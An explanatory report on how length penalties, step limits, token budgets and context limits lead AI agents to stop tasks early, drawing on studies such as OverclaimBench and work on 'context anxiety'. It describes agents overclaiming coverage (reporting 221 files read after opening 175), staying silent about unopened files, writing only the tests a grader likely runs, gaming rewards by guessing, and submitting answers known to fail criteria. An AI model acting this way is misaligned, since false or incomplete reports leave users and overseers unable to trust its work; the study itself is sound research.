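# How Resource Pressure Produces Premature Stopping and Misreported Completion in AI Agents

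## How an AI agent works, stops and reports

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools, such as a file reader or a command line, reads what they return, and continues until it ends the task itself or something cuts it off. People use agents for jobs that take many steps, such as writing and reviewing software or searching large collections of documents. At the end, the agent writes a final report that tells the user what it did. After a long task, the user often has little other information about the work.

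Agents sometimes stop before the work is done and report that it is finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, describe one such run from OverclaimBench, their set of file-review tasks for agents. The agent, Claude Opus 5, had to review the 221 files and roughly 11,500 lines of code in a payments service and recommend in one page whether to release it. The instructions also asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. It opened 175 files, stopped, and reported that it had read all 221, "not a sample". One of the 46 unopened files contained a defect that the researchers had planted, an account balance that ignored the direction of each entry, and the agent missed it.

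Nothing forced the agent to stop there. The model's context window could have held the whole repository about ten times.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions, limits and stopping rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the two work together in its developer documentation. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text, tool calls, or both. The harness runs the tools and returns the results, and the model replies again. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. The harness then passes that reply to the user as the final answer, and the run ends.

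Anthropic's example is a request to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the code and the test file, edits the code and runs the tests again. Then it writes that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass. The trajectory, the full record of tool calls, results and messages, contains the test run that shows this message is true. But the loop would have ended the same way if the model had skipped the second test run and written the same message.

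In this design, the same message stops the run and reports on it. GitHub calls the harness of its coding agent "purely mechanical" and lets the model decide when to stop. Its software sends a signal whenever the loop ends, which means only that the agent is idle and ready for the next message. A separate signal marks a task as complete. Developers can add a check that runs when the agent finishes, but the basic loop does not compare the report with the trajectory.

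The agent in the payments review ended its run by declaring the work done, one of three ways a run can end. A harness can also cut a run off, even while the model is still making tool calls. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns (passes through the loop) or the money spent. A cap of two turns would have ended the test-fixing run before the edit. A run that hits the turn cap returns an error instead of a final report, so the user knows the work is incomplete.

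Finally, the agent may stop for input from the user. Some harnesses pause for approval before the agent changes a file or runs a command. If the user refuses, the model receives a rejection and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. The model can also end with a question, such as whether to continue with the remaining files. The harness treats this question the same way as an announcement of success, because both are replies without a tool call. The user's answer starts the loop again.

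Premature stopping occurs when an agent ends an unfinished task even though it still has the resources to continue, for example when it leaves files unread despite having room to read them. A run that hits a hard limit does not count.

### Tokens, context windows and compaction

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Tokens are also the usual measure of an agent's work and cost. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Everything in a run takes up space in the window, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, each file the agent opens, and the model's own reasoning and replies. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens. Smyth and colleagues counted 99,792 tokens in the payments repository, and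 the smallest window among the proprietary models they tested was 500,000 tokens.

The context window fills during a run because each new tool result is added to all the earlier ones. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, well before the window is full. This effect is known as context rot. The model can't generate anything more once the window is full.

The usual remedy is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* defines as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this automatically near the limit. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as providers with their own compaction functions.

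Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when the conversation is summarized. The list of files the agent has opened could be lost too. An agent that retains only a line about having reviewed the main modules might then report a complete review, without meaning to mislead, because it no longer has a record of which files it hadn't reviewed. This is unlikely in the payments review, where the code filled about a tenth of the context window.

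### Reinforcement learning in outline

Developers train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, usually many times. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Smyth and colleagues note that an agent's score is often a single number for the whole attempt. If an attempt skipped some files, found the main defect and ended with a confident report, a high score makes all three more likely. The score also depends on what the grader can inspect. A grader that sees only the final report cannot directly tell whether the agent read a file or merely mentioned it.

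### Four kinds of resource pressure

Resource pressure here means any limit on tokens, steps, context or time, or any penalty for using them, whether it is real or the agent only believes it is. Two kinds act during training, and two act while the agent works.

A length penalty is a term in the training reward that lowers the score as the output grows longer, so the shorter of two equally good solutions scores higher. It is meant to save money and time, since models can spend many tokens on reasoning that doesn't improve the result.

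Cut-offs in training can favor shorter attempts even when the reward formula doesn't include length. Developers cap the number of steps or tokens in each attempt because long attempts use a lot of compute. An attempt that reaches the cap ends wherever it is, perhaps with no answer for the grader to score, so an attempt that finishes in time can score better.

Limits can also be visible to the model at run time. With the feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer sets a token budget for a whole task and the model receives a running countdown. Anthropic works through a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

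| Step in the audit | New tokens | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons and calls a tool | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| It reads the result, reasons and calls a second tool | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| It reads the second result and writes its findings | 7,200 | 81,000 |

This agent stopped with four fifths of its budget unused, which is not a fault if the audit was complete. The budget is an advisory target that the model can pace itself against and may exceed. A separate, enforced limit truncates any single response that grows too long. Some Claude models also receive an automatic notice of their remaining context window after each tool call. A limit that the model has no sign of can cut off a run, but the model cannot react to it beforehand.

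Effort and brevity settings are the last kind. An effort setting indicates how much reasoning and work the model should put into a request, and lower settings use fewer tokens. Anthropic says that effort governs the depth of each step, while a budget governs the total amount of work. A model could take an instruction to be brief as a reason to do less as well as to write less.

The payments review is hard to explain with this list. The agent ran at high effort. The run used Claude Code, where Anthropic does not offer task budgets, and Opus 5 is not among the models that receive notices about remaining context. Pressure in training could still be the cause, but so could something unrelated to resource pressure, such as the model treating the remaining files as routine, and one run is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

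### Satisficing

Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for settling for a result that is good enough. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces the concept to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explains that people rarely have all their options in front of them and must search for them. His decision maker forms a view of how good an option ought to be, called an aspiration level, and takes the first option that reaches it. For example, a house seller with a price in mind accepts the first offer at that price. On the classical account, people search until the cost of searching further equals the expected gain, but they would have to estimate both, and the situation is often too complicated for that.

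Aspiration levels change with experience, rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. Simon did not consider this a flaw, because it lets people choose with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information. He also described the related method of replacing an abstract goal with a tangible subgoal whose achievement someone can observe and measure.

Both ideas apply to agents, with some caution. "Review this code thoroughly" is an abstract goal, and a grader's score is a tangible one. If training teaches a model what counts as good enough, it will teach the standard that satisfied the grader, which may be lower than the user's. The psychologist Jon Krosnick later applied satisficing to people who answer surveys, and his research offers a human comparison. But satisficing explains only why an agent stops early, not why it misreports its work,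 since the house seller who takes the first good offer has no need to exaggerate how many buyers came to look.

### Four outcomes that look alike

A user who reads only the final report can easily confuse four outcomes. Smyth and colleagues ran several agents on the same payments repository, and their sample runs show how much these outcomes differ.

An agent may stop because the work is finished. In one case, Claude Fable 5 divided 221 files of code among six subagents, which are additional agents that each do part of a job and report back. Together they read every line, so the report's claim of full coverage was true.

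An agent may also leave work unfinished and say so. In another run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 opened 167 files, eight fewer than it had in the run that ended with the false claim. This time it gave the user a usable account of its work, reporting that it had read about 100 files in full and had only searched the others for particular problems.

Misreported completion is work that an agent leaves unfinished without disclosing it, and it takes two forms. One is an overclaim, an explicit statement that the agent's own trajectory contradicts, as when Opus 5 reported 221 files after opening 175. The other is silence about the unfinished work, as when GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, opened 136 files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That statement was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the model did not mention the 85 files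 it had never opened. A reader of either report would probably believe, wrongly, that the agent had opened all 221 files.

Finally, an agent may do all the work in good faith and report it accurately but still get the answer wrong. It can read a defect without noticing it. The Opus 5 run that disclosed its gaps had read all four files with planted defects in full, but it caught only two of the four. Such errors are sometimes hard to distinguish from misreporting. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a mathematical proof with a faulty step. Some runs approved the proof after restating the step in its correct form, as though the model had recognised a familiar argument and not checked the one it was given. That could pass for an honest mistake, but the same reports stated that every step had a justification, and the faulty step had none.

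Whether a report counts as an overclaim depends on whether it agrees with the trajectory, regardless of the agent's intent or whether its answer is correct.

### Two questions about cause

Whether resource pressure causes agents to stop early is a separate question from whether it causes them to report unfinished work as finished. Evidence on the first is easily mistaken for an answer to the second because the number of false reports depends on both. That number equals the number of unfinished runs multiplied by the share of those runs that are reported as finished.

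Resource pressure can increase false reports by causing more early stops, even if the agent is no more likely to misreport each one. Suppose that an agent stops early in 20 of 100 runs and misreports half of those, which makes 10 false reports. If a tighter token budget raises the early stops to 40 and the agent still misreports half, the false reports double to 20.

To show that pressure affects an agent's tendency not to disclose unfinished work, an experiment has to vary the pressure on the same tasks and find a change in the share of unfinished runs that the agent doesn't disclose. Even this comparison can mislead, because pressure may also change how much the agent leaves undone, and one missing file may be easier to overlook in a report than fifty.

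## How length penalties and step limits in training reward stopping early

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a score that penalizes length can teach an agent to stop early. Developers penalize length because attempts otherwise tend to grow. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to judge whether programs written for coding competitions are correct. In a run without length control, its median attempt grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 training steps. The share of attempts that the training system aborted, nearly always for running out of time, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%.

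A length penalty that removes this kind of waste may do no harm, but it could also teach an agent to leave work undone, depending on which attempts it penalizes and how heavily.

### Which attempts pay

The simplest length penalty charges every attempt:

R = c − γL

Here c is 1 if the grader accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise, L is the length in thousands of tokens, and γ is the penalty per thousand tokens. A short failure scores higher than a long one, so an agent with no chance of solving a task scores highest by giving up at once. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists a variant called L1, which subtracts a penalty for the distance between the answer's length and a target length, whether or not the answer is correct. L1 also penalizes answers that are shorter than the target, so it does not simply favour the shortest attempt.

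Other developers charge only correct attempts:

R = c × (1 − γL)

*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this scoring rule as one of the most straightforward ways to encourage short answers. Every failure scores 0 regardless of length, so failing quickly brings no advantage, while a short success scores higher than a long one.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used a gentler version to train a small coding agent at Microsoft Research. A successful attempt of n tokens earns

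R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N

The penalty starts after the first N tokens, and α sets its strength. Each doubling beyond N adds about 0.69α to the penalty, so each further thousand tokens adds less than the last. Failed attempts earn 0. The count n includes the agent's reasoning and tool calls but not what the tools return. When an agent opens a long file, the request and any reasoning about the file count toward n, but the file's contents do not.

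### When stopping scores higher

Suppose that an agent could answer now, after L thousand tokens, with success probability p. It could also keep working until L′ thousand tokens and answer with probability p′. If every attempt pays for length, the expected reward is p − γL for answering now and p′ − γL′ for continuing. Continuing scores higher only if

p′ − p > γ(L′ − L)

In words, the gain in success probability must exceed the cost of the extra tokens. If only correct attempts pay, the expected rewards are p(1 − γL) and p′(1 − γL′). As long as γL′ stays below 1, the condition becomes

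p′ − p > pγ(L′ − L) / (1 − γL′)

The cost on the right now shrinks with p, because an attempt that fails pays nothing.

For example, let success be 0.6 at 20,000 tokens and 0.7 at 40,000. With a price of 0.01 per thousand tokens on every attempt, stopping at 20,000 has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.40. The other values follow in the same way:

| Price per thousand tokens | Who pays | Stop at 20,000 | Continue to 40,000 | Higher reward |
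|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Every attempt | 0.40 | 0.30 | Stopping |
| 0.01 | Correct attempts only | 0.48 | 0.42 | Stopping |
| 0.002 | Every attempt | 0.56 | 0.62 | Continuing |
| 0.002 | Correct attempts only | 0.576 | 0.644 | Continuing |

A user who cares only about success would want the agent to continue in all four cases. Stopping earns more reward than continuing once the penalty rate exceeds 0.005 if every attempt is penalized, or 0.00625 if only correct attempts are.

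The two formulas differ more on hard tasks. Suppose the agent has no chance of success if it stops at 20,000 tokens and a 0.1 chance if it continues to 40,000. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, penalizing every attempt gives an expected reward of −0.20 for stopping and −0.30 for continuing, so the agent should give up. Penalizing only correct attempts gives 0 for stopping and 0.06 for continuing.

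Training reinforces the lengths that score best, so the agent moves toward stopping when that scores better than continuing, without having to calculate the comparison. Some engineers make the same comparison explicit in software that decides when to cut a model off. *OS-Pruner* (2026) sets how much confidence must increase to justify one more token. *STARE* (2026), which stops agents that answer questions about long videos, treats one percentage point of accuracy as worth 10% of the tokens in an average run. *GainCtrl* (2026) ends an agent's attempt when the predicted gain from continuing falls to a threshold, and its designers decide beforehand how much quality they will give up. A length penalty also trades quality for shorter runs, but developers may not know how much quality they have given up until they test the agent.

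The size of the length penalty γ in the formula can also be a poor guide to how strongly training favors short attempts, because many training methods score attempts against each other. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If every attempt in the group succeeds, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels γ, so a tiny penalty favors short attempts as strongly as a large one. If every attempt fails and failures are also penalized for length, the shortest failure gets the strongest reinforcement.

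Developers can avoid this. Before applying the length penalty, Kim and colleagues discard any group in which all attempts had the same task result. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) skips the division, so small differences in reward produce small updates.

### Attempts that reach the limit

Cut-offs in training can also favour early stopping. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model's own output determines how long an attempt lasts, whereas in classic reinforcement learning the environment usually ends it. Developers therefore need cut-offs, and they have to decide how to score an attempt that reaches the limit.

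Many training methods score an attempt as a failure if it hits the limit. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) cap training responses at 2,000 tokens and mark a response wrong if it is cut off before the final answer. Deng and colleagues give a reward of 0 to attempts that exceed the token budget, but they exclude attempts that exceed the time limit from training. The agent learns to avoid whatever led to a zero but learns nothing from an excluded attempt. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies the full length penalty to any attempt that hits the maximum. Kim and colleagues give half the reward if the work was correct when the limit cut it off.

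When overrunning scores 0, an agent can't succeed by continuing past the limit, so near the limit it does better to submit any answer that has some chance of passing. This is sensible while the limit applies, but the agent may learn a general habit of finishing early and keep it when it has more room. It can learn this habit from the scores alone, without ever seeing the limit.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this with web agents, which click, type and search to complete tasks on websites. They gave three copies of a 12-billion-parameter model limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps per attempt, and trained each copy to imitate its own successful attempts. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for length. The agent with the 5-step limit learned quickly at first, then got worse with more training. In evaluation it often stopped prematurely, although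 it was allowed many more steps.

Most of these tasks take about six steps, so a 5-step limit removes many of the successful attempts an agent could have learned from. The researchers note that the limit also leaves less training data, which may explain part of the drop in performance. Having less data does not as easily explain why the agent stopped before using all its steps.

Raising the fixed limit did not solve the problem. In a larger experiment on WebVoyager, a set of 427 tasks on real websites, the untrained model succeeded on 55.8%. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps raised the success rate to 59.1%, while training with a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2%. The 10-step agent took fewer steps as training went on, while the 30-step agent began to explore aimlessly. The best result, 64.8%, came from a limit that grew from 10 to 30 during training. That agent first learned to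 take direct routes, then to backtrack and search again once the limit allowed it.

Learning to finish within a limit can also be an improvement. Kim and colleagues evaluated their coding agent in a harness it had not trained with. The original model hit the 150-turn cap in 31.6% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for the trained agent, and the success rate rose from 43.8% to 56.4% after training. Fewer turns are therefore weak evidence of premature stopping unless the quality of the work also falls.

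### What penalties did in training

In the clearest example with tool-using agents, a length penalty reduced both the success rate and the number of turns. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information over several turns, using ordinary reinforcement learning with and without the penalty. They tested both versions on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research agents, with a limit of 48 turns and 20,000 tokens. The penalty lowered the success rate from 29.50% to 22.58% and the average number of turns from 5.41 to 4.66. Both averages were far below the turn limit.

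Although the penalty in this experiment was stronger on easier questions, attempts at hard questions also became shorter, from an average of 4,065 tokens to 3,426. The result shows that a penalty can greatly reduce an agent's success, but it does not show what the agent left out. Some of the turns it skipped may have been searches that would have found the answer.

In a single training run, Deng and colleagues saw a length penalty first help and then coincide with a decline. Their agent receives a program, runs tests and, if it suspects a fault, must produce an input that makes the program fail. The penalty subtracts 0.6 from an attempt's reward only if three conditions hold: the attempt scored at least 0.9, it was longer than three quarters of the best attempts at the same task, and at least a quarter of the group shared the top score. These conditions exempt failures and rare successes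 on difficult tasks. But each training step recalculates the length threshold, so it falls as attempts get shorter.

With the penalty always on, the median attempt shrank from 25,900 tokens to 17,200. At that point the mean reward peaked at 0.777, and the agent broke 62.3% of the faulty programs. As further training cut the median to 12,900 tokens, the reward fell to 0.755, the success rate to 59.1%, and the median number of turns from 10 to 7. Only 1.1% of attempts still ended in an abort, so there was little waste left to remove.

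The decline is small, and training time increased along with compression, so the penalty may not have caused all of it. Mean reward also declined late in a comparison run without a penalty.

Zhuang and colleagues varied the strength of the pressure more directly. They trained models to choose between options, with reasoning but no tools, and charged 0.0001 for each token beyond a soft budget. Their test used pairs of cases that differ in one decisive detail, and a model had to get both right. Results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

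| Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 tokens | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 tokens | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 tokens | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 61.7% |

Accuracy fell most on cases where the model had previously needed long reasoning. With the 2,048-token budget, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on cases that had taken fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken between 2,048 and 4,095. On a separate set of more ordinary questions, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points across all these settings, so a developer who checked only those questions would have missed most of the decline.

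A length penalty can still be useful. Without one, about a third of the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces on the paired cases hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with a tenth under the 3,072-token budget. Before this training, a 9-billion-parameter model failed to finish on more than half of the cases. With the 3,072-token budget, it got 59.9% of pairs right, up from 53.3%.

Kim and colleagues likewise report no noticeable drop in performance from their logarithmic penalty. They introduced it in the third of five training rounds, and the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, kept rising, reaching 61.5%.

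### Charging less for difficult work

The usual reply to these results is that the problem is that the length penalty is fixed. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too strong for hard tasks, which need long reasoning, and too weak for easy ones. They also find a flaw in how group comparison handles length. Failed attempts score 0 regardless of length, but they still count in the group average. If two of eight attempts succeed, with an average length of 20,000 tokens, the formula in effect compares each success with a baseline of 5,000. A success of normal length then receives less reinforcement than it should.

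Their alternative compares the lengths of correct attempts only with each other and multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that succeeded. With two successes out of eight, the penalty has a quarter of its full strength. They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (AIME 2025):

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
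|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Fixed penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Penalty scaled by difficulty | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The scaled penalty did better on both tests, but the fixed penalty did most of its harm on the easier one, where it cut answers to less than a quarter of their length. A strong enough penalty can evidently remove necessary steps from easy work too, since too weak a penalty on easy tasks could not have caused that harm. On a second model, the scaled penalty lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by one point compared with training without a penalty.

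Ling and colleagues treat a longer answer as a sign of a harder problem. A correct answer of length n earns 1 + α/n^γ, where γ is now an exponent. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, an increase from 300 to 600 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.07, while an increase from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by less than 0.01. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward cut GSM8K answers from 1,629 tokens to 218 and accuracy from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024, the model used 29% fewer tokens and its accuracy went from 54.7% to 55.7%, a difference too small to mean much on a test of 30 problems.

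These are mathematics questions that a model mostly answers in one go. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that can search or run code in *Learning When Not to Act*. They warn that a uniform penalty on tool calls may suppress useful exploration. In their method, a successful attempt can lose at most one eighth of its reward for excess calls if 2 of 16 attempts at the task succeeded, and up to seven eighths if 14 did. Across three models, average performance was 7% to 10% higher than with ordinary training, and the agents made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls. The method also makes the agent try some attempts without tools and changes how it learns from individual tokens, so the penalty may account for only part of the improvement. The tasks were also short, with at most about two or three tool calls each, so the results are weak evidence about a review of 221 files.

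Other developers adjust the length penalty during training. *LACONIC* (2026) criticizes fixed penalties for training toward a goal that differs from the real task, and instead adapts the penalty so that attempts meet a token budget on average. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward by a length factor that depends on the task's difficulty. They report performance comparable to training without length control.

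In response to this result, Deng and colleagues switched the penalty on and off during training. When it was off, the agent could again earn full reward for long attempts. Compared with a run without length control from the same starting point, the alternating schedule produced shorter attempts and fewer timeouts, and avoided the late decline in reward. The finished agent used 22% to 33% fewer tokens than the untrained model in the same harness and broke 62.67% of faulty programs, up from 40.61%.

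Wan and colleagues dropped the length penalty. They argue that answers to easy tasks become wordy because those tasks stop providing a training signal. Once every attempt at an easy task succeeds, all the attempts score the same, so only hard tasks still change the model, and those changes also lengthen its answers to easy tasks. They use distillation, training the model to imitate a teacher, only on tasks where every attempt succeeded. The teacher is a running average of the model's own earlier versions, which still answered concisely. Ordinary training continues on the other tasks.

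On BrowseComp-Plus, attempts at easy questions were nearly the same length under this method as under the length penalty (2,706 and 2,708 tokens). But attempts at hard questions averaged 4,252 tokens, slightly more than under ordinary training, and the success rate was 30.72%, compared with 22.58% under the length penalty. The penalty probably lowered the success rate by shortening attempts at hard questions. Two other versions of the method scored 29.60% and 31.65%, also no worse than ordinary training. In a mathematics experiment, the best version shortened answers to easy problems from 997 tokens to 859 and raised overall accuracy from 42.90% to 44.20%.

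*Settle* (2026) similarly argues for teaching a model when to stop. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 94.73% accuracy with an average of 2,904 tokens. The original model, capped so that it averaged 3,115 tokens, reached 87.70%. A cap on length therefore lowers accuracy more than is necessary to save those tokens.

The replies show that developers can make agents more concise without making them worse, but not that adjusting the penalty for difficulty is enough. Wan and colleagues' agent lost almost a quarter of its successes under a penalty that already adjusted for difficulty.

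### Early stopping without a length penalty

The success probability in the stopping rule is the probability that the grader accepts the work, which may differ from the probability that the work is complete. If a shallow check accepts 90% of attempts at 10,000 tokens and the same share at 40,000, the reward gives no reason to continue past 10,000, and any length penalty makes stopping there the better choice.

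In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu, who trains and evaluates coding agents, describes an agent that would reason privately about which tests the evaluation was likely to run. It would then write a couple of easy tests, pass them and declare the task done, without covering edge cases or meeting the actual requirement. Fu does not regard this as cheating, since the agent does not tamper with the tests or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Fu attributes the problem to the agent aiming for whatever it guesses the grader will accept, not to length penalties, and has seen it get worse as models become larger and more capable.

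The account gives no counts and doesn't compare training methods, so it is evidence that the behaviour occurs, but not of how often or why. Deng and colleagues measured something similar in a diagnostic run that rewarded their agent only for the right verdict on a program, with no term for length. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, guessing "faulty" every time would usually have been right. The agent's average number of tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of attempts without any tool use rose from 45% to over 70%. Training reward rose, while accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

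To address this, the researchers changed what the grader checked. An agent that calls a program faulty now earns most of the reward only if it supplies an input that makes the program fail. Weak grading can therefore lead agents to skip work in the same way a length penalty does, and an agent that stops early may have been trained under both.

### What the experiments measured

Most research on length penalties does not measure stopping directly. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, name accuracy and token count as the field's two primary metrics. Neither metric distinguishes an agent that quit too soon from one that worked efficiently and made a mistake. Wan et al. and Deng et al. also counted turns, which is closer to a direct measure. Shen et al. report observing premature stopping directly but do not give a rate.

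Kim and colleagues attribute 7% of their agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified to premature termination and 90.8% to gaps in reasoning. The agent failed on 38.5% of tasks, so by this count premature termination caused fewer than 3 failures per 100 tasks. The figure covers only the agent after training, so it can't show whether the length penalty raised or lowered the rate.

None of these experiments compared final reports with trajectories to see whether a penalty or limit made the reports less honest, so they don't show whether an agent that stops early will say so or claim to have finished. Deng and colleagues had experts check 400 of their agent's written diagnoses, and 83% were correct. But the diagnoses describe faults in someone else's program, not the agent's own work, and the audit did not compare different length penalties.

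Kim and colleagues found that when their agent failed after 80 or more steps, it had almost always acknowledged that its patch was incomplete and submitted it anyway. Their analysis does not distinguish between telling the user and acknowledging the problem only elsewhere in the trajectory. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a GitHub repository from 2022. It noted that the one it had found dated from 2021 and did not meet the criteria, then gave it as the answer. A tight step limit probably does not explain this, because the agent had trained with the growing limit.

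## How agents react to token budgets and context limits they can see

Length penalties and cut-offs in training can teach an agent to stop early even if it never sees a limit. Many agents do see a limit at run time and have to judge whether the rest of the task will fit within it. A harness can supply the exact number of tokens left, but the agent has to estimate how many more the task will take.

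### How an agent learns of its limits

Some Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, receive notices of how much context they have left. Developers do not write these notices or switch them on. A notice might show that the model has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. Anthropic also includes the total size of the context window in the standing instructions of every request to these models. Newer models such as Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 do not receive the notices, though a developer can give these models an explicit task budget.

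Other harnesses state a budget once in the instructions, offer a tool for checking what is left, or send a warning only when the context window is nearly full. An agent that gets no notice can still see its long history of tool results, but it has to guess how much of the window that history takes up.

Agents are poor at estimating how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let five models work through tasks without a limit. They then replayed each attempt, pausing at every turn to ask the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. On software problems from SWE-bench, the ranges contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. In all twenty combinations of model and task type, the models guessed too low more often than too high.

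An agent that underestimates how many tokens it needs tends to run out rather than give up. Lin and colleagues found that, on attempts that later failed, models that had used 60% of the budget still predicted success more than 70% of the time. Stopping when the model declared a task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some abandoned attempts would have succeeded.

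To stop early for lack of tokens, an agent must make the opposite mistake and either overestimate the remaining work or underestimate the tokens it has left.

### Cognition's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025 Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new model raised Devin's score on Cognition's end-to-end tests by 12%, according to Marcu (2025) in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*. But near the end of its context window, the model began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. Cognition's researchers also saw it take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of tokens, even with plenty left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

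Cognition called this "context anxiety". The name describes behaviour and does not imply that the model feels anything.

The company worked around this by switching on a trial version of the model with a window of one million tokens but capping use at 200,000, and the shortcuts stopped. Sonnet 4.5 normally has a window of 200,000 tokens, so the agent appeared to have more room but could use no more than before. This rough experiment suggests that the model's estimate of its limit caused the shortcuts. Nolan gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is also unclear why a model that receives a running count would estimate its remaining tokens wrongly.

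Anthropic saw the same model wrap up tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, so it added context resets to its harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show this behaviour in the same harness, and the resets had become "dead weight". Neither company's account covers whether the agent disclosed the missing work in its final reports.

### The MIT study of context anxiety

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure context anxiety systematically in *Lost in Context*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented at ICML 2026. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of disks, but each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks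 take 7 moves and 12 disks take 4,095.

Six models had to write out every move in a single response, without tools. Each received 270 problems with between 2 and 12 disks, which left 1,585 usable attempts after technical errors. Language models acting as judges then read the reasoning and flagged any statement that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. The researchers classed a failure as anxiety-driven if the model abandoned the task and gave such a reason:

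| Model | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's report, has one of the lowest shares. But Cognition saw the behaviour as the window filled over a long run, while the puzzle starts with an almost empty window and requires a long answer.

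The researchers also asked each model to estimate how many tokens its answer had taken. In flagged attempts the estimates were about 24% too high, and in the others 19% too low. To compare accuracy fairly, they fitted the equation

Y = α + βC + μ + γ + ε

Here Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, C marks a flagged attempt, μ adjusts for the model, γ adjusts for the number of disks, and ε is the remaining error. The estimate for β was −0.153, meaning that flagged attempts were correct 15.3 percentage points less often than unflagged ones after adjusting for model and disk count. Flagged attempts that succeeded were about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer.

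### Whether overestimating causes the refusals

Igbinedion and colleagues propose that a model overestimates the length of the answer, concludes that it can't finish, and gives up. Their results fit this account, but they also fit several other explanations.

The experiment did not vary the budget. Every model ran with the largest output limit its provider allowed, and the prompt did not mention a limit. The experiment therefore did not compare the same model when it appeared to have more room and when it appeared to have less, as Cognition's workaround did. An attempt that goes badly might also produce both a complaint about length and a failure. The equation cannot rule this out, because it adjusts for the model and the number of disks but not for how each attempt went.

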